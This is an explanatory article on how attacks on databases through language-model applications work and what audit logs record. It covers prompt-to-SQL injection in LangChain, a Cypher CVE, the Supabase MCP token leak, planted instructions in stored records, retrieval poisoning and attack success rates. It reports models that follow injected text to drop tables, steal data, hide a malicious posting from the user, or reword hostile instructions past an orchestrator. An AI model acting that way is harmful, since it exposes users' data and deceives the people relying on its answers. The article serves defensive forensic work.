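# Why database attacks made through language models are hard to detect, and what logs would need to record

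## From a user's question to a database command

Large language models are programs that produce text in reply to text. Many applications now connect one to a database so that people can ask about stored records in ordinary language without learning a query language. The model produces the text of a database query, search or write, which is called a generated command. The application's middleware, the software between the user, model and database, prepares the model's input and runs the generated command.

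This arrangement gives attackers a route to the data, because anyone who can influence the text the model reads can influence the command. The database receives a valid command from a legitimate account and logs it like any other. Such attacks are hard to reconstruct because the text that caused the command passed through other components, which may have kept no copy, or a copy that nobody can match to the command.

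### One question, one query

SQL is the standard language of relational databases, which keep data in tables. Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, define text-to-SQL as translating a user's question into SQL using the database's schema, which describes its tables and columns. Given the question "How many orders were placed in 2023?" and an `Orders` table with a `year` column, the output is `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023`. In their notation, the system looks for the query Q that maximises Pr(Q | q, S), the probability of Q given the question q and the schema S. The formula has no term for who is asking or what that person is allowed to read.

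LangChain, a widely used open-source middleware, shows what surrounds the translation in a working application. Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2025), in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, took apart its SQL chain, a ready-made component that answers each question with a single query. They built a small job market with a chat window, using LangChain 0.0.189 and a GPT-3.5 model from 2023. A user, Alice, asks for the five best-paid jobs in London. The request then takes this path:

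1. The application's code passes Alice's question to LangChain.
2. LangChain fills in a prompt template. The template tells the model to act as an expert in PostgreSQL (the database system), to limit the number of rows and to use only the columns shown. It also lays out a form with four fields, for the question, the SQL query, the query's result and the final answer. LangChain inserts the schema, the row limit and, at the very end, Alice's question.
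3. The model continues the text and so fills in the query field. LangChain makes it stop at the label of the result field, because the model would otherwise invent the rows.
4. LangChain cuts the query out of the model's text and runs it on the database.
5. LangChain appends the returned rows to the prompt and calls the model a second time. The model fills in the answer field, and the application shows that answer to Alice.

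The assembled context is everything the model receives at one step: instructions, user text, schema, retrieved data and earlier results. In the second model call, it includes rows from the database. In a job market, those rows hold text that other users typed into a form.

The sample code connects to the database through a shared account, `postgres`, a single login that the application uses for all its users. In the test application, this account had permission to access every table and run any kind of statement, so only the wording of the prompt could limit what Alice saw.

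### Several queries in a loop

An agent repeats these steps as often as the task requires. The middleware gives the model a list of functions, called tools, and the model replies with either text for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The middleware runs the function, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. Developers can connect these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to link models to databases and other services. A chain can also be a tool. The agent in *From Queries to Insights* (2025) has six tools, one of which is a complete single-query pipeline that the agent can call repeatedly with reworded questions.

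The agent in LangChain's *Build a SQL agent* has four tools, which list the tables, return table definitions with three sample rows from each table, check a draft query for common mistakes, and run a query. The checking tool calls the model again, and the model may rewrite the draft. If the database returns an error, the model receives the error text and writes a new query. This can repeat until a query succeeds or the agent reaches a limit.

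*Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at Text-to-"Big SQL"?* (Eizaguirre, Tissen and Sánchez-Artigas, 2026) lists the SQL behind each tool of a similar agent. To find how many superheroes have blue eyes, the agent runs `SHOW TABLES`, fetches the definitions of two tables with `SHOW CREATE TABLE`, has the model check a draft query, and then runs a count that returns 234. It may also fetch sample rows. The database receives at least four statements, and only the last one answers the question. The checking stage took the largest share of the elapsed time for all ten models timed, between 42 and 72 per cent, although the check itself runs no SQL. Commands that belong to one question can therefore reach the database seconds apart.

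Harder tasks produce more SQL statements. Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, collected 44 runs in which OpenAI's o3 model had to combine data from two separate databases. The runs averaged 12.67 SQL queries each, of which about seven explored tables and columns, a little over four attempted part of the answer, and 1.26 attempted the whole. They contrast this with the targeted queries that ordinary end-user applications send. The count depends heavily on the agent and the task. *SQLAgent* (2026) reports that another agent, Spider-Agent, averaged eleven model calls but only three database calls per question on a benchmark of large enterprise databases.

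### Graph databases and vector search

The process is nearly the same for a graph database, which stores items as nodes and the connections between them as relationships. Neo4j is a common graph database, and translating a question into its query language, Cypher, is called text-to-Cypher. *GraphRAG for Engineering Diagrams* (Alimin and Schweidtmann, 2026) describes a tool that answers questions about chemical plants this way. The software fetches the graph's schema, the model writes a Cypher query from the question and the schema, Neo4j executes it, and the model answers from the result. The function returns both the answer and the Cypher query, so the calling program could store them together. In an example run in LangChain's documentation, the model turns the question "Who played in Top Gun?" into a query for every actor node with an acted-in relationship to the film. The database returns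 four names, and the model puts them into a sentence.

The schema in the prompt can be large. Tadayon and Gupta (2026), in *Graphs RAG at Scale*, describe a graph of investment funds at their employer, Capital Group, with about 79 kinds of node and 57 kinds of relationship. They give the model all of these, along with each node's properties, the direction of the connections and a written description of every label. The main source of error was still the query, where the model picked the wrong property or label. The database rejects malformed Cypher, which Alimin and Schweidtmann count as a safety benefit, but this check covers only syntax. A well-formed query that reads the wrong nodes still runs, and Neo4j's *Effortless RAG With Text2CypherRetriever* does not guarantee that a generated query will return correct results.

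Vector search finds documents by similarity of meaning. An embedding model turns each document and the question into a vector, a list of numbers. The index then returns the documents whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the question's. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. A retrieval pipeline fetches data from a database or document index, by vector search or another method, and gives it to the model to answer from.

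In the simplest form of vector search, the model writes no command, but many systems let it write filters that narrow the search. LangChain's *How to do "self-querying" retrieval* describes a retriever in which a model derives conditions from the question, and the software applies them to the documents' metadata, the labelled fields stored with each document. The developer must first describe those fields to the model, as MongoDB explains for its own database. This description serves the same purpose as the schema in text-to-SQL. *Evaluation of LLMs in retrieving food and nutritional context for RAG systems* (2026) describes a system in which a question about food can produce the filter "protein > 12 g". The database discards every food that fails the condition and runs the similarity search on the rest. If the filter has a syntax error or misnames a field, the software asks the model for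 a looser one that mentions only the food group, so the final search may lack conditions that the user stated. Such a filter cannot change or delete data, but it limits which documents the model can read.

### Why fixed queries are easier to audit

In a conventional application, a developer writes each query in advance as a template, a fixed string in the source code with gaps for values such as a customer number. According to Dave and colleagues, early text-to-SQL systems also filled in fixed SQL structures, and they handled unfamiliar schemas badly.

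LangChain's guide to SQL agents contains both kinds of query. The tool that looks up a table's definition uses a template that ends in `name=?`, and the program passes the table's name to the database separately as the value for the question mark. The tool that runs queries calls `cursor.execute(query)`, where `query` is whatever string the model wrote.

Suppose an auditor finds a statement from the first tool in a database log. Searching the source code for its text leads to one line, and the surrounding code shows which function runs the statement and why. The same search for a statement from the second tool finds nothing, because the text was never in the code. The nearest match is `cursor.execute(query)`, the line that runs every command the tool generates. To learn why this particular command ran, the auditor needs the model's output and the assembled context that preceded it.

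An auditor of a conventional application can also list its queries beforehand and treat anything else in the log as suspect. No such list is possible when a model generates the commands, because the same question can produce different queries. LangChain's guide shows three queries for the question of which music genre has the longest tracks on average. They use different column names, and one requests a single row while the others request five. *AgentSM* (2026) treats this variation between runs as inherent in text-to-SQL agents and notes that common techniques exploit it by generating several candidate queries for one question.

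The difference is one of degree, since some conventional programs also assemble SQL while they run, and analysts type queries by hand. But the program's code can still be inspected, and an analyst often has a personal account.

Templates also keep commands and data apart. The value that fills the question mark cannot change the statement, whatever the user types. This is the standard protection against SQL injection, the older attack in which text from a user breaks out of its place in a query and becomes part of the command. A prompt has no equivalent of the question mark, so the developer's instructions, the user's question and the rows from the database all reach the model as text, and the model may treat any of it as an instruction. Prompt injection is text that exploits this to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the attacker types it to the model, and indirect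 if it is in data that the model reads, such as a job description in the market Alice was searching.

### An invented example: the support assistant

Consider an invented online shop whose employees use an assistant to handle customer support. The assistant is an agent with one shared database account, `support_app`. It reads three tables: `tickets`, `messages` (what customers and staff wrote on each ticket) and `customers`. It can also post a reply to a ticket, which the customer then sees. One morning an employee asks for a summary of today's open tickets, and the model writes three queries, one after another:

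```sql
SELECT id, subject, customer_id FROM tickets
  WHERE status = 'open' AND opened_on = CURRENT_DATE;
SELECT ticket_id, body FROM messages
  WHERE ticket_id IN (8812, 8815, 8821);
SELECT id, name FROM customers
  WHERE id IN (301, 377, 402);
```

The ticket numbers in the second query and the customer numbers in the third come from the result of the first. The model then reads the messages and reports a late parcel, a refund request and a lamp that arrived broken. It posts no reply, and nothing has gone wrong. But it has read three messages written by people outside the company while it had access to customer records and a way to send text out.

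The assistant runs 100,000 generated commands a day, or a little over one a second on average. In busy periods it runs bursts of 20 a second, with commands from several employees' requests interleaved under the same account name.

Every component on the path could record its part. A database audit log is the database's own record of who ran which command and when. A trace is a linked record of one request across components, and each step in it is a span. LangChain, for instance, offers a tracing service that stores the steps, tool calls and prompts of a run once the developer enables it. The table lists what each component of the shop's assistant could record if its operators chose to. The last row applies only if the shop adds vector search, for example over its help pages.

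| Component | Its part in the request | Record it could write |
|---|---|---|
| Support web application | Signs the employee in and accepts the question | Employee's identity, session, time, question as typed |
| Middleware | Builds the assembled context, calls the model, carries out tool calls | Trace with one span per step: full context, model output, order of steps |
| Model service | Returns text or a tool call | Model version, input, output, time |
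| Database tool or MCP server | Receives the tool call and opens the database connection | Tool name, arguments, result or error |
| Database | Executes the command under `support_app` | Audit log entry: account, time, command text |
| Reply function | Posts text to a ticket | Ticket number, reply text, time |
| Vector index | Applies the filter and ranks documents by similarity | Search text, filter, identifiers of the documents returned |

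## Attacks that pass through the model, and the traces they leave

An attacker can reach a database behind a language model without a database login. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes the model in such attacks as a go-between that carries the attacker's influence to a component that trusts the model's output. A model with tools can become a confused deputy, a program that a user tricks into using permissions the user lacks. According to the paper, the weakness usually lies in the application around the model rather than in the model itself.

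The evidence left behind depends largely on where the hostile text entered. If the attacker typed it into a chat window, the web application may have logged it with the attacker's login. If it was in a database record or an indexed document, it took effect in someone else's session, perhaps weeks later, and the recorded login is that person's.

### A direct request

Pedro and colleagues ran seven attacks against their own job-market application, 30 times each, with gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 set to minimum randomness. Where possible, they tested both LangChain's chain and its agent. All generated commands ran under the shared `postgres` account.

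| Attack | Where the hostile text entered | Success, chain | Success, agent | What reached the database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy a table | Chat | 100% | 100% | `DROP TABLE` |
| Change a record | Chat | 100% | 100% | `UPDATE` of one user's phone number |
| Copy out a table | Chat | 100% | 100% | `SELECT` of all users' contact details |
| Get past a ban on writing | Chat | 100% | 100% | `DROP TABLE` |
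| Get past a ban on reading other users' data | Chat | 100% | 100% | `SELECT` of another user's email address |
| Falsify an answer | Stored job description | 100% | 60% | Ordinary `SELECT` of job descriptions |
| Take over an account in several steps | Stored job description | Not possible | 100% | `UPDATE` of an email address between ordinary `SELECT`s |

These figures describe a model and a library from 2023. A later version of the study, *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues), gives the same rates for LangChain 0.1.0 with 20 runs per attack. The researchers picked the seven attacks from many they had tried, so the rates measure how reliably a finished attack works when repeated and exclude the failed attempts that came before it.

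The first three attacks needed no skill, because LangChain's default prompt didn't limit what a user could ask for. The attacker could describe the change in plain English and the model wrote the SQL. To stop this, the researchers added a ban on write operations to the prompt. When the attacker bluntly asked the model to ignore the ban, it wrote a refusal where the query should have been. The model broke the ban when the attacker's message included an invented record showing that the same request had already succeeded.

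The failure of the ban on reading other people's data left less of a trace. The researchers put the logged-in user's number into the prompt and told the model to return only that user's records. When user 1 asked for the email address of user 2, the model wrote a query with the conditions `user_id = 2 AND user_id = 1`, which no row can satisfy. When user 1 instead claimed to be user 2, the model dropped the second condition. The real user 2 would have produced the same query by asking for their own address, and both queries would run under `postgres`, so the database log cannot distinguish them. The web application could, if it stored user 1's session with the question.

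A `DROP TABLE` in a job market's log is easy to notice. How much an investigator can learn from the command alone depends on the attacker's aim, and data theft by `SELECT` is hard to identify this way.

Attackers also leave traces while they prepare. Pedro and colleagues assume an attacker who knows neither the source code nor the schema, and who first gets the chatbot to describe the tables and then rewords the request until it works. Neither step may look odd in the database log, since the middleware fetches the schema for every question anyway. The chat transcript would show a user asking about table names and then repeatedly rewording the same request. Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV* describes a similar pattern with Pandora, a proof-of-concept agent that the security company Trend Micro built to study such attacks. A plain request for employee records ended in an error.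 The attacker then supplied made-up question-and-answer pairs that tied the logged-in user's name to the restricted tables, and Pandora produced the data although two prompts forbade it. An application that kept both messages would have a record of the failed request and the bypass that followed.

### The disputed severity of a Cypher flaw

Graph databases are vulnerable to the same kind of request. CVE-2024-8309 is a flaw in GraphCypherQAChain, the LangChain class that turns a question into Cypher and runs it. According to *CVE-2024-8309 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, LangChain 0.2.5 lets an attacker inject database commands through the prompt. The attacker can then create, change or delete nodes and relationships, extract sensitive data, or read other customers' data in a shared database.

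NVD scores the flaw 9.8 out of 10 (critical), while huntr.dev, the bug-bounty platform that assigned the identifier, scores it 4.9 (medium). The two organisations agree on three of the eight inputs to the score: the attacker needs no prior privileges, no one else has to do anything, and the damage stays within the same security boundary. On the other five, NVD describes an easy attack over a network with a high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability, while huntr.dev describes a difficult attack that requires local access and has a low impact on all three.

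Red Hat's *CVE-2024-8309* also gives a score of 4.9, using the same inputs as huntr.dev. The company rates the impact as low because LangChain explicitly tells operators, in its documentation for the class, to set up role-based access control, which limits what each database account may do, and because an attacker needs an exposed endpoint that accepts user input.

Both reasons concern the deployment more than the code. A chatbot open to customers is such an endpoint, and its account's permissions decide whether a hostile query can erase the graph or only read part of it. For a public chatbot whose account has full permissions, NVD's figure seems the better description, and the low availability impact in the other two scores is hard to reconcile with a flaw that can delete all data. For an internal tool with a restricted read-only account, 4.9 is defensible. The database log would hold the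 Cypher statement in either case, but to judge the damage, an investigator would also need to know which permissions the account held at the time of the attack.

### An instruction stored in a record

In the falsified-answer attack, the attacker posted a job through the ordinary web form, without using the chat window. The job description included a sentence written for the model to indicate that no jobs were available. When another user asked for the descriptions of existing jobs, the model wrote a normal query, `SELECT "description" FROM job_postings`. The results included the planted sentence, and the model then told the user that there were no postings.

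The database log contains only a correct command that answers an innocent user's question, because the attack happened in the model's second call, after the database had finished its work. The planted text remains in a row of `job_postings`, but the audit log records the command and not necessarily the rows it returned. If the attacker later edits the posting, the evidence is lost unless the application kept the assembled context.

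The attack worked every time against the chain and in 60 per cent of runs against the agent. In the agent's other runs, the model either left the posting out of its answer or listed it with the rest, where the hostile text would have been visible to the user.

Park's stored attack on Pandora ends outside the database. The attacker uses a field that customers can fill in, such as delivery instructions, to store text telling the model to send an email. When a customer service representative asks for that customer's purchase record, Pandora reads the text and sends colleagues a fake internal security notice with a link to a malicious site. The database log again shows one legitimate read. The email leaves a trace in the mail system, where it appears to come from the company's own service.

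### Several steps behind one question

An agent can act on what it has just read, so a stored instruction can trigger new commands. Pedro and colleagues' seventh attack used this to take over another user's account. An innocent user asked the agent for the descriptions of all job postings. The agent read them, including one with a planted instruction, and then ran an `UPDATE` that replaced the victim's email address with the attacker's. It queried the job postings again and answered the original question, leaving out the malicious posting. The attacker could then have entered the victim's account by resetting the password.

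That database's log would contain a `SELECT`, an `UPDATE` and the same `SELECT` again, all under `postgres`. The site sends the same kind of `UPDATE` whenever someone changes their address. The only login attached to the session belongs to the person who asked about jobs.

PaLM 2 and Llama 2, also from 2023, carried out the attack less cleanly. They changed the address but then either mentioned the attack in the answer or kept repeating the `UPDATE` without ever finishing. That repetition would be easy to see in a database log. The researchers attributed these failures to the models' trouble with complicated instructions and found no sign that the models had recognised an attack. The multi-step attack failed against GPT-4 in the first version of the study but succeeded in the later one.

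That later version also tested the attacks on five open-source applications. Two hired security analysts had up to three hours per application, and they succeeded with almost every attack that the application's design allowed. One application's code blocked write queries, and another ran exactly one query per question, so a planted instruction could not trigger a follow-up. The multi-step attack was the hardest, partly because some applications truncated long query results, which cut off the planted text. The researchers analysed the attacks using a record of every user prompt, model output and intermediate step, which operators of such applications may not have.

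A well-known 2025 demonstration targeted Supabase, a hosted database service with an open-source MCP server. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes the scenario, devised by a team called General Analysis. A developer asks Cursor, an AI code editor connected to the database through MCP, to list the latest support tickets. One ticket contains instructions to the assistant. Cursor follows them, reads the private table `integration_tokens`, which holds access keys, and posts its contents as a new message in the same ticket, where the attacker can read them.

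The account was `service_role`, which is exempt from row-level security, the database's rules about which rows each user may see. The database log would show only a read of one table and an insert into another, both permitted. The text that caused them is in the support messages, where a customer wrote it. Cursor received that text and issued both commands, so a record of its session would connect the text to the commands.

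In *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), Supabase accepts the main point. It writes that connecting an agent to a live production database without further safeguards risks leaking data, and that this is also true of other vendors' databases. Supabase had wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow commands inside them, and had tested the warnings on weaker models, but they reduced the risk without removing it. It mainly advises keeping agents away from production data. It also recommends logging all MCP queries and leaving manual approval of each tool call switched on, though tired users may approve everything.

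Supabase disputes the claim that MCP bypasses its row-level security. It says the security remains fully enforced, but adds that the server may operate with higher privileges, "as was this case". The two accounts are consistent because the rules stayed in force but did not apply to the role the server used. The distinction matters little to an auditor, because either way the database received an authorised command and had no basis for refusing it.

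The two sides also differ slightly on the read-only setting, which stops the assistant from writing stolen data into a ticket. Willison says it removes one of the three conditions for the attack, a way to send data out, leaving access to private data and exposure to untrusted text. He still sees enormous risk in a read-only connection, and Supabase calls prompt injection its main concern even in that mode. With writing blocked, stolen data would have to leave through another tool, and the database logs would not show it leaving.

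A multi-step attack can work without planted text. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an insider who asks for the total tax paid in all regions, then for the total excluding North. If North has a single taxpayer, the difference is what that person paid. Each query is a harmless aggregate that the rules allow. An auditor would have to notice that the same person asked for both totals, but under a shared account the database log does not record who asked for either.

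When several models share the work, one of them can also reword the hostile text before it reaches the next. *OMNI-LEAK* (2026) studies an orchestrator, a model that passes tasks to other agents, one of which queries a database. It reports that the SQL agent, GPT-4.1 mini, reworded the hostile instruction so that its purpose was no longer apparent, and that the orchestrator, Claude Sonnet 4, could not detect it. A log kept only at the orchestrator would have stored the harmless-looking paraphrase. In one class of attack on these systems, GPT-4.1 withstood an average of 28 to 250 queries per successful attack, depending on the set-up, compared with 6 to 42 for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. The size of the database made no apparent difference.

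### Success rates on newer models

Wang and colleagues ran the study that comes closest to updating the 2023 experiments. They created 25 attacks for each of 14 techniques and finalized all 350 before testing. They tested four models in the same open-source agent, DB-GPT. In May 2026 they also tested two commercial services, Databricks Genie Code and BigQuery's conversational agent. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded for four of the techniques.

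| Technique | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Databricks | BigQuery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL planted in a table field or column comment | 44% | 48% | 24% | 24% | 0% | 24% |
| False claim of access rights planted in the data | 0% | 16% | 4% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Protected value rebuilt from several permitted queries | 16% | 28% | 32% | 44% | 0% | 12% |
| False rule in a text document that conflicts with the database | 12% | 12% | 8% | 52% | 80% | 84% |

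Each cell covers 25 attacks, so the gap between Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 in the top row is a single attack. The fall from 100 per cent in 2023 to 48 per cent reflects differences in method as well as progress. Pedro and colleagues repeated attacks they knew worked, while Wang and colleagues measured how often untested attacks succeeded. In the first three rows, Wang and colleagues also counted any unauthorised effect as a success, even one confined to a single reply. Wang and colleagues' figures still show that planted SQL reached recent models through a database often enough to matter.

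Databricks blocked every planted query, often citing the policy it had to follow, but adopted the false rule four times out of five. The last row counts an answer as falsified when its figure came within 10 per cent of the attacker's. In such a case the SQL may be entirely proper and no data stolen or damaged, so the database log would show no sign of the attack. The researchers could report only success rates for the two commercial services, because neither exposes the execution traces they used to measure severity elsewhere.

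Two broader tests from October 2026 are not specific to databases, but they cover later models. In *On Task, Off Track* (2026), conventional injected instructions with a fixed goal, tested on the AgentDojo benchmark of prompt-injection cases for agents, succeeded on the first attempt in 0.8 per cent of cases against GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.7 per cent against Claude Opus 5 and none against Gemini 3.7 Flash. When the attacker aimed for an incorrect result close to the user's own task, the rates rose to 13.7, 3.4 and 5.4 per cent. The attacks that succeed most often against current models may therefore be those whose commands look most like what the user wanted.

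*INFUSE* (2026) found higher rates over a different mixture of mostly smaller or older models, from 8.4 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 41.9 per cent for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On average, 19.6 per cent of the attacked runs were compromised according to a language model acting as judge, and 15.4 per cent according to a rule-based check. The two methods disagreed on whether some attacks had worked, even though the evaluators had the agents' recorded runs, far more evidence than a database log gives an investigator.

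### Altered documents in a search index

An attacker can get in through a retrieval pipeline, possibly without any generated command. The attacker contributes a document, the pipeline indexes it, and a later question on a related subject brings it into the model's context. The search runs under the pipeline's own account and may use the same code every time, but the attacker controls the content of the results.

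He (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, tested this on a system that answers questions about British building regulations. These questions suit the test because the right answer is often a number, such as the width of an escape stair. For each of 150 questions, the experiment added up to five passages containing a wrong value. An attack counted as successful only if the answer gave the attacker's value, lacked the correct one and was not a refusal. With five passages per question, 33 of the 150 attacks succeeded. Users had little chance of noticing, since the wrong answers sounded as confident as the right ones.

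The search returned the planted passage every time, even when there was only one, although the attack succeeded more often with more passages. An index log that lists the documents returned would therefore show that the model had received hostile text, even in the many cases where its answer was correct. Investigators would also need the answer to tell whether the text had any effect.

Even a complete list of returned documents can miss the source. The system uses LightRAG, open-source software that searches both text passages and a graph of entities and relationships that it builds automatically from the documents. The descriptions in the graph are not labeled with their source documents. In a further experiment, He left one legitimate amendment off the list of approved documents, so a filter blocked its passages. Its wording still reached the model through the graph's descriptions in 14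 of the 16 cases that could show it, and the poison had reached the model the same way. An auditor looking for the amendment among the returned passages would have wrongly concluded that the model never received it.

Park describes another variant, in which the application keeps a vector store of earlier questions and their results. An attacker can add an entry with a chosen title through a comment or feedback form. When someone later asks about something similar, the application answers from that entry, so the question that triggers the attack may cause no query to the main database. The hostile text could have arrived long before, through a web form whose log shows no connection to the affected users, and the same entry can reach many of them over time.

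In all these cases, the investigator needs the record from the day the document was indexed, showing who supplied it, when, and through which account. Without it, they may find the altered passage and still not know how it got there.

### Demonstrations and real intrusions

The cases described so far are laboratory tests, proofs of concept and a vulnerability report. None documents an attacker using the method to steal from the owner of a live system. For ethical reasons, the researchers installed local copies of the five applications that the hired analysts broke into, rather than attacking sites in use. Supabase wrote in September 2025 that nobody had reported a customer data leak through its MCP server, but that is a vendor's statement about one product at one time.

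Such intrusions may still have happened. A victim that kept only its database log would see a trusted account reading a table it was allowed to read, and could easily blame a stolen password, a dishonest employee or a bug. There would be few reports if the attacks were rare, but also if they were common and seldom traced to their cause.

### The support assistant under attack

In the invented online shop, suppose that the customer behind ticket 8821, the one about the broken lamp, had added a paragraph to the complaint that addresses the assistant, asks for the shop's customer list and wants it in the reply. An employee asks for a summary of today's open tickets, exactly as before, and the assistant writes these queries:

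```sql
SELECT id, subject, customer_id FROM tickets
  WHERE status = 'open' AND opened_on = CURRENT_DATE;
SELECT ticket_id, body FROM messages
  WHERE ticket_id IN (8812, 8815, 8821);
SELECT id, name, email FROM customers;
```

It then calls the reply function with the number 8821 and the customer list. The function stores the text in `messages`, using the same fixed `INSERT` as for any other reply, and the customer reads it on the ticket page. The employee receives the same summary as before.

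The first two queries are identical to those from the harmless morning. The third has no `WHERE` clause and one extra column, but an employee's request for a mailing list would have produced the same query. A more careful attacker could have asked only for the customers with tickets open that day. The third query would then have kept its `WHERE` clause and differed from the harmless one only by the word `email`.

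The database audit log has all four statements under `support_app`, mixed with commands from other employees' requests. The web application's log contains the name of an employee who did nothing wrong. The reply function's record is more useful if someone reads it, because it contains the stolen list and the ticket number. The hostile paragraph remains in `messages`, as one row among the other complaints, until someone deletes it.

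The middleware and the model service each handled the paragraph, the third query and the reply in a single run, so a trace from either could show them in order. If the shop never turned on tracing and the model service kept no records, the investigator can find the instruction in one table and the query in the audit log, but no entry connecting them.

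## What the database's own log shows, and what detectors can learn from it

An investigator with only the database audit log can usually tell which commands ran, but not who wanted them run. The log's level of detail depends on its settings, and several useful ones are off by default.

### An audit entry, field by field

PostgreSQL can copy every statement into its ordinary server log. pgAudit's *Open Source PostgreSQL Audit Logging* documents an extension that adds details an auditor can search, such as the kind of command and the table it used. Suppose the shop runs this extension, logs all reads and writes, and asks for a separate entry for each table. On the harmless morning, the assistant's third query would produce this entry, a single line wrapped here to fit:

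```
2026-10-05 09:14:07.412 UTC support_app shop [21877]: LOG:  AUDIT:
  SESSION,48213,1,READ,SELECT,TABLE,public.customers,
  "SELECT id, name FROM customers WHERE id IN (301, 377, 402);",
  <not logged>
```

| Field | Value in this entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2026-10-05 09:14:07.412 UTC | When the server wrote the entry |
| Account | `support_app` | The database login that ran the command |
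| Database | `shop` | The database on that server |
| Process | 21877 | The server process behind this connection |
| Audit type | SESSION | Which of pgAudit's two logging modes produced the entry |
| Statement number | 48213 | A count of the calls made over this connection |
| Substatement number | 1 | A count of the commands run inside that call |
| Class and command | READ, SELECT | The kind of command |
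| Object | TABLE, `public.customers` | The table that the command used |
| Statement | `SELECT id, name FROM …` | The full SQL text |
| Parameters | `<not logged>` | Values that the program passed separately from the SQL text |

The time, account, database and process come from a prefix that the administrator defines for all log lines, and pgAudit adds the rest. By default, pgAudit logs no statements. With read logging enabled, the entry includes the SQL text, but the object fields stay blank for a `SELECT` unless the administrator also turns on the `log_relation` setting.

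pgAudit leaves out parameters by default as well. A generated command usually has its values inside the SQL text, so the log contains all of it. A developer's fixed query appears with gaps instead. On the morning of the attack, the shop's reply function would store the stolen customer list with a fixed command, `INSERT INTO messages (ticket_id, body) VALUES ($1, $2)`, followed in the log by `<not logged>`. The log would contain neither the ticket number nor the stolen text. With parameter logging on, it would contain both, and so a second copy of the customer list. An administrator can limit the length of logged values, and pgAudit then replaces a longer one with `<long param suppressed>`.

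pgAudit does well when a command's text is misleading. Its documentation gives the example of a script that creates a table called `important_table` but joins the name from two pieces, `'import'` and `'ant_table'`, while it runs. A search of the ordinary log for the table's name would find nothing. pgAudit adds an entry for the command that the script finally executed, with the full name. An attacker who persuades a model to write obfuscated SQL of this kind therefore doesn't keep the table's name out of the log.

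The PostgreSQL extension pgAudit cannot reliably audit superusers, the accounts that bypass the database's permission checks, and only a superuser can change its settings. The sample code behind the job market connected as `postgres`, which is conventionally the superuser's name. With that setup, a command generated by the language model could in principle turn off logging for later commands.

Oracle's *UNIFIED_AUDIT_TRAIL* has a longer list of fields, including the SQL text, the values of bind variables (Oracle's name for parameters), the schema and name of the object, a transaction number, and an error code that is zero if the action succeeded. Oracle's *DBA_AUDIT_TRAIL* describes an older view for installations that don't use unified auditing. The view includes the database account, the operating-system login, the client's host machine and the user's terminal. These fields help identify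 an employee who connects from a workstation. When the client is middleware, the host is the application server and the login is the one that the middleware runs under, regardless of who asked the question.

The newer view also has a client identifier and application contexts, where an application can put the end user's name if its developers write the code to do so.

Neither system has a field for the question or for the text that the model read before it wrote the command. Neither logs the returned rows, though pgAudit can log how many there were through another setting that is off by default. An investigator can run the query again, but the data may have changed since.

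### Two reads that look alike

On the afternoon of 5 October, a manager at the shop asks the assistant for a customer list to send out a newsletter. The next morning, the paragraph in the broken-lamp ticket makes the assistant read the same data for an attacker. The log contains these two entries:

```
2026-10-05 15:40:22.108 UTC support_app shop [21877]: LOG:  AUDIT:
  SESSION,51907,1,READ,SELECT,TABLE,public.customers,
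  "SELECT id, name, email FROM customers;",<not logged>

2026-10-06 09:12:51.630 UTC support_app shop [21902]: LOG:  AUDIT:
  SESSION,3318,1,READ,SELECT,TABLE,public.customers,
  "SELECT id, name, email FROM customers;",<not logged>
```

The two log entries differ in time, process and statement number, none of which shows why a query was run. Row counts would not help either, because both queries return every customer.

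A more careful attacker's query may differ from an ordinary one only by the word `email`. pgAudit's object logging mode can pick out reads of such a column. The administrator grants a designated audit role the right to read `customers.email`, and pgAudit then writes an entry whenever a command reads that column. This limits the log to the reads that matter most, but every legitimate lookup of a customer's email address produces an entry that looks the same as the attacker's.

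### How the user's identity disappears

The shop's log records only the shared account, `support_app`. In an older kind of system, each employee might have had a database login, and the account field would have identified a person.

Connection pooling removes most of the remaining information about who sent each command. Opening a database connection takes time, so applications commonly keep a few open and lend them to whichever request needs one next. The process number in the log then identifies a connection that many people have used. An agent makes this worse because the pool can lend the connection to someone else while the model writes each query. The following four commands from the morning of the attack come from two employees, A and B. The last column is not in the log.

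| Time | Process | Statement number | Command | Employee who asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:12:50.902 | 21902 | 3316 | `SELECT` on `messages` | A |
| 09:12:51.114 | 21877 | 60240 | `SELECT` on `tickets` | B |
| 09:12:51.377 | 21902 | 3317 | `SELECT` on `customers` | B |
| 09:12:51.630 | 21902 | 3318 | `SELECT` on `customers` | A |

Statement 3318, the hostile read, belongs with 3316, which returned the planted paragraph. Statement 3317, the read between them, belongs to someone else. An investigator could easily take all three for one employee's work because they are consecutive on one connection.

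*Security and guardrails*, from the database vendor Exasol, describes the same gap in the company's MCP server, through which an AI assistant can query an Exasol database. The server doesn't currently keep its own audit log, but its queries appear in Exasol's standard audit tables as ordinary database sessions. Exasol recommends a dedicated account, such as `mcp_readonly`, and supplies a query that lists the session, SQL text, start time and duration of each statement the account ran.

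A dedicated account separates the assistant's commands from other traffic, but it can identify a person only in some deployments. When the server that connects the assistant to the database runs on one employee's computer, the database password is in that employee's configuration file, and the account can be personal. When the server accepts connections over a network, it doesn't require users to log in and uses one set of database credentials, so all colleagues who can reach it appear in the log under the same name. Exasol advises restricting network access to compensate.

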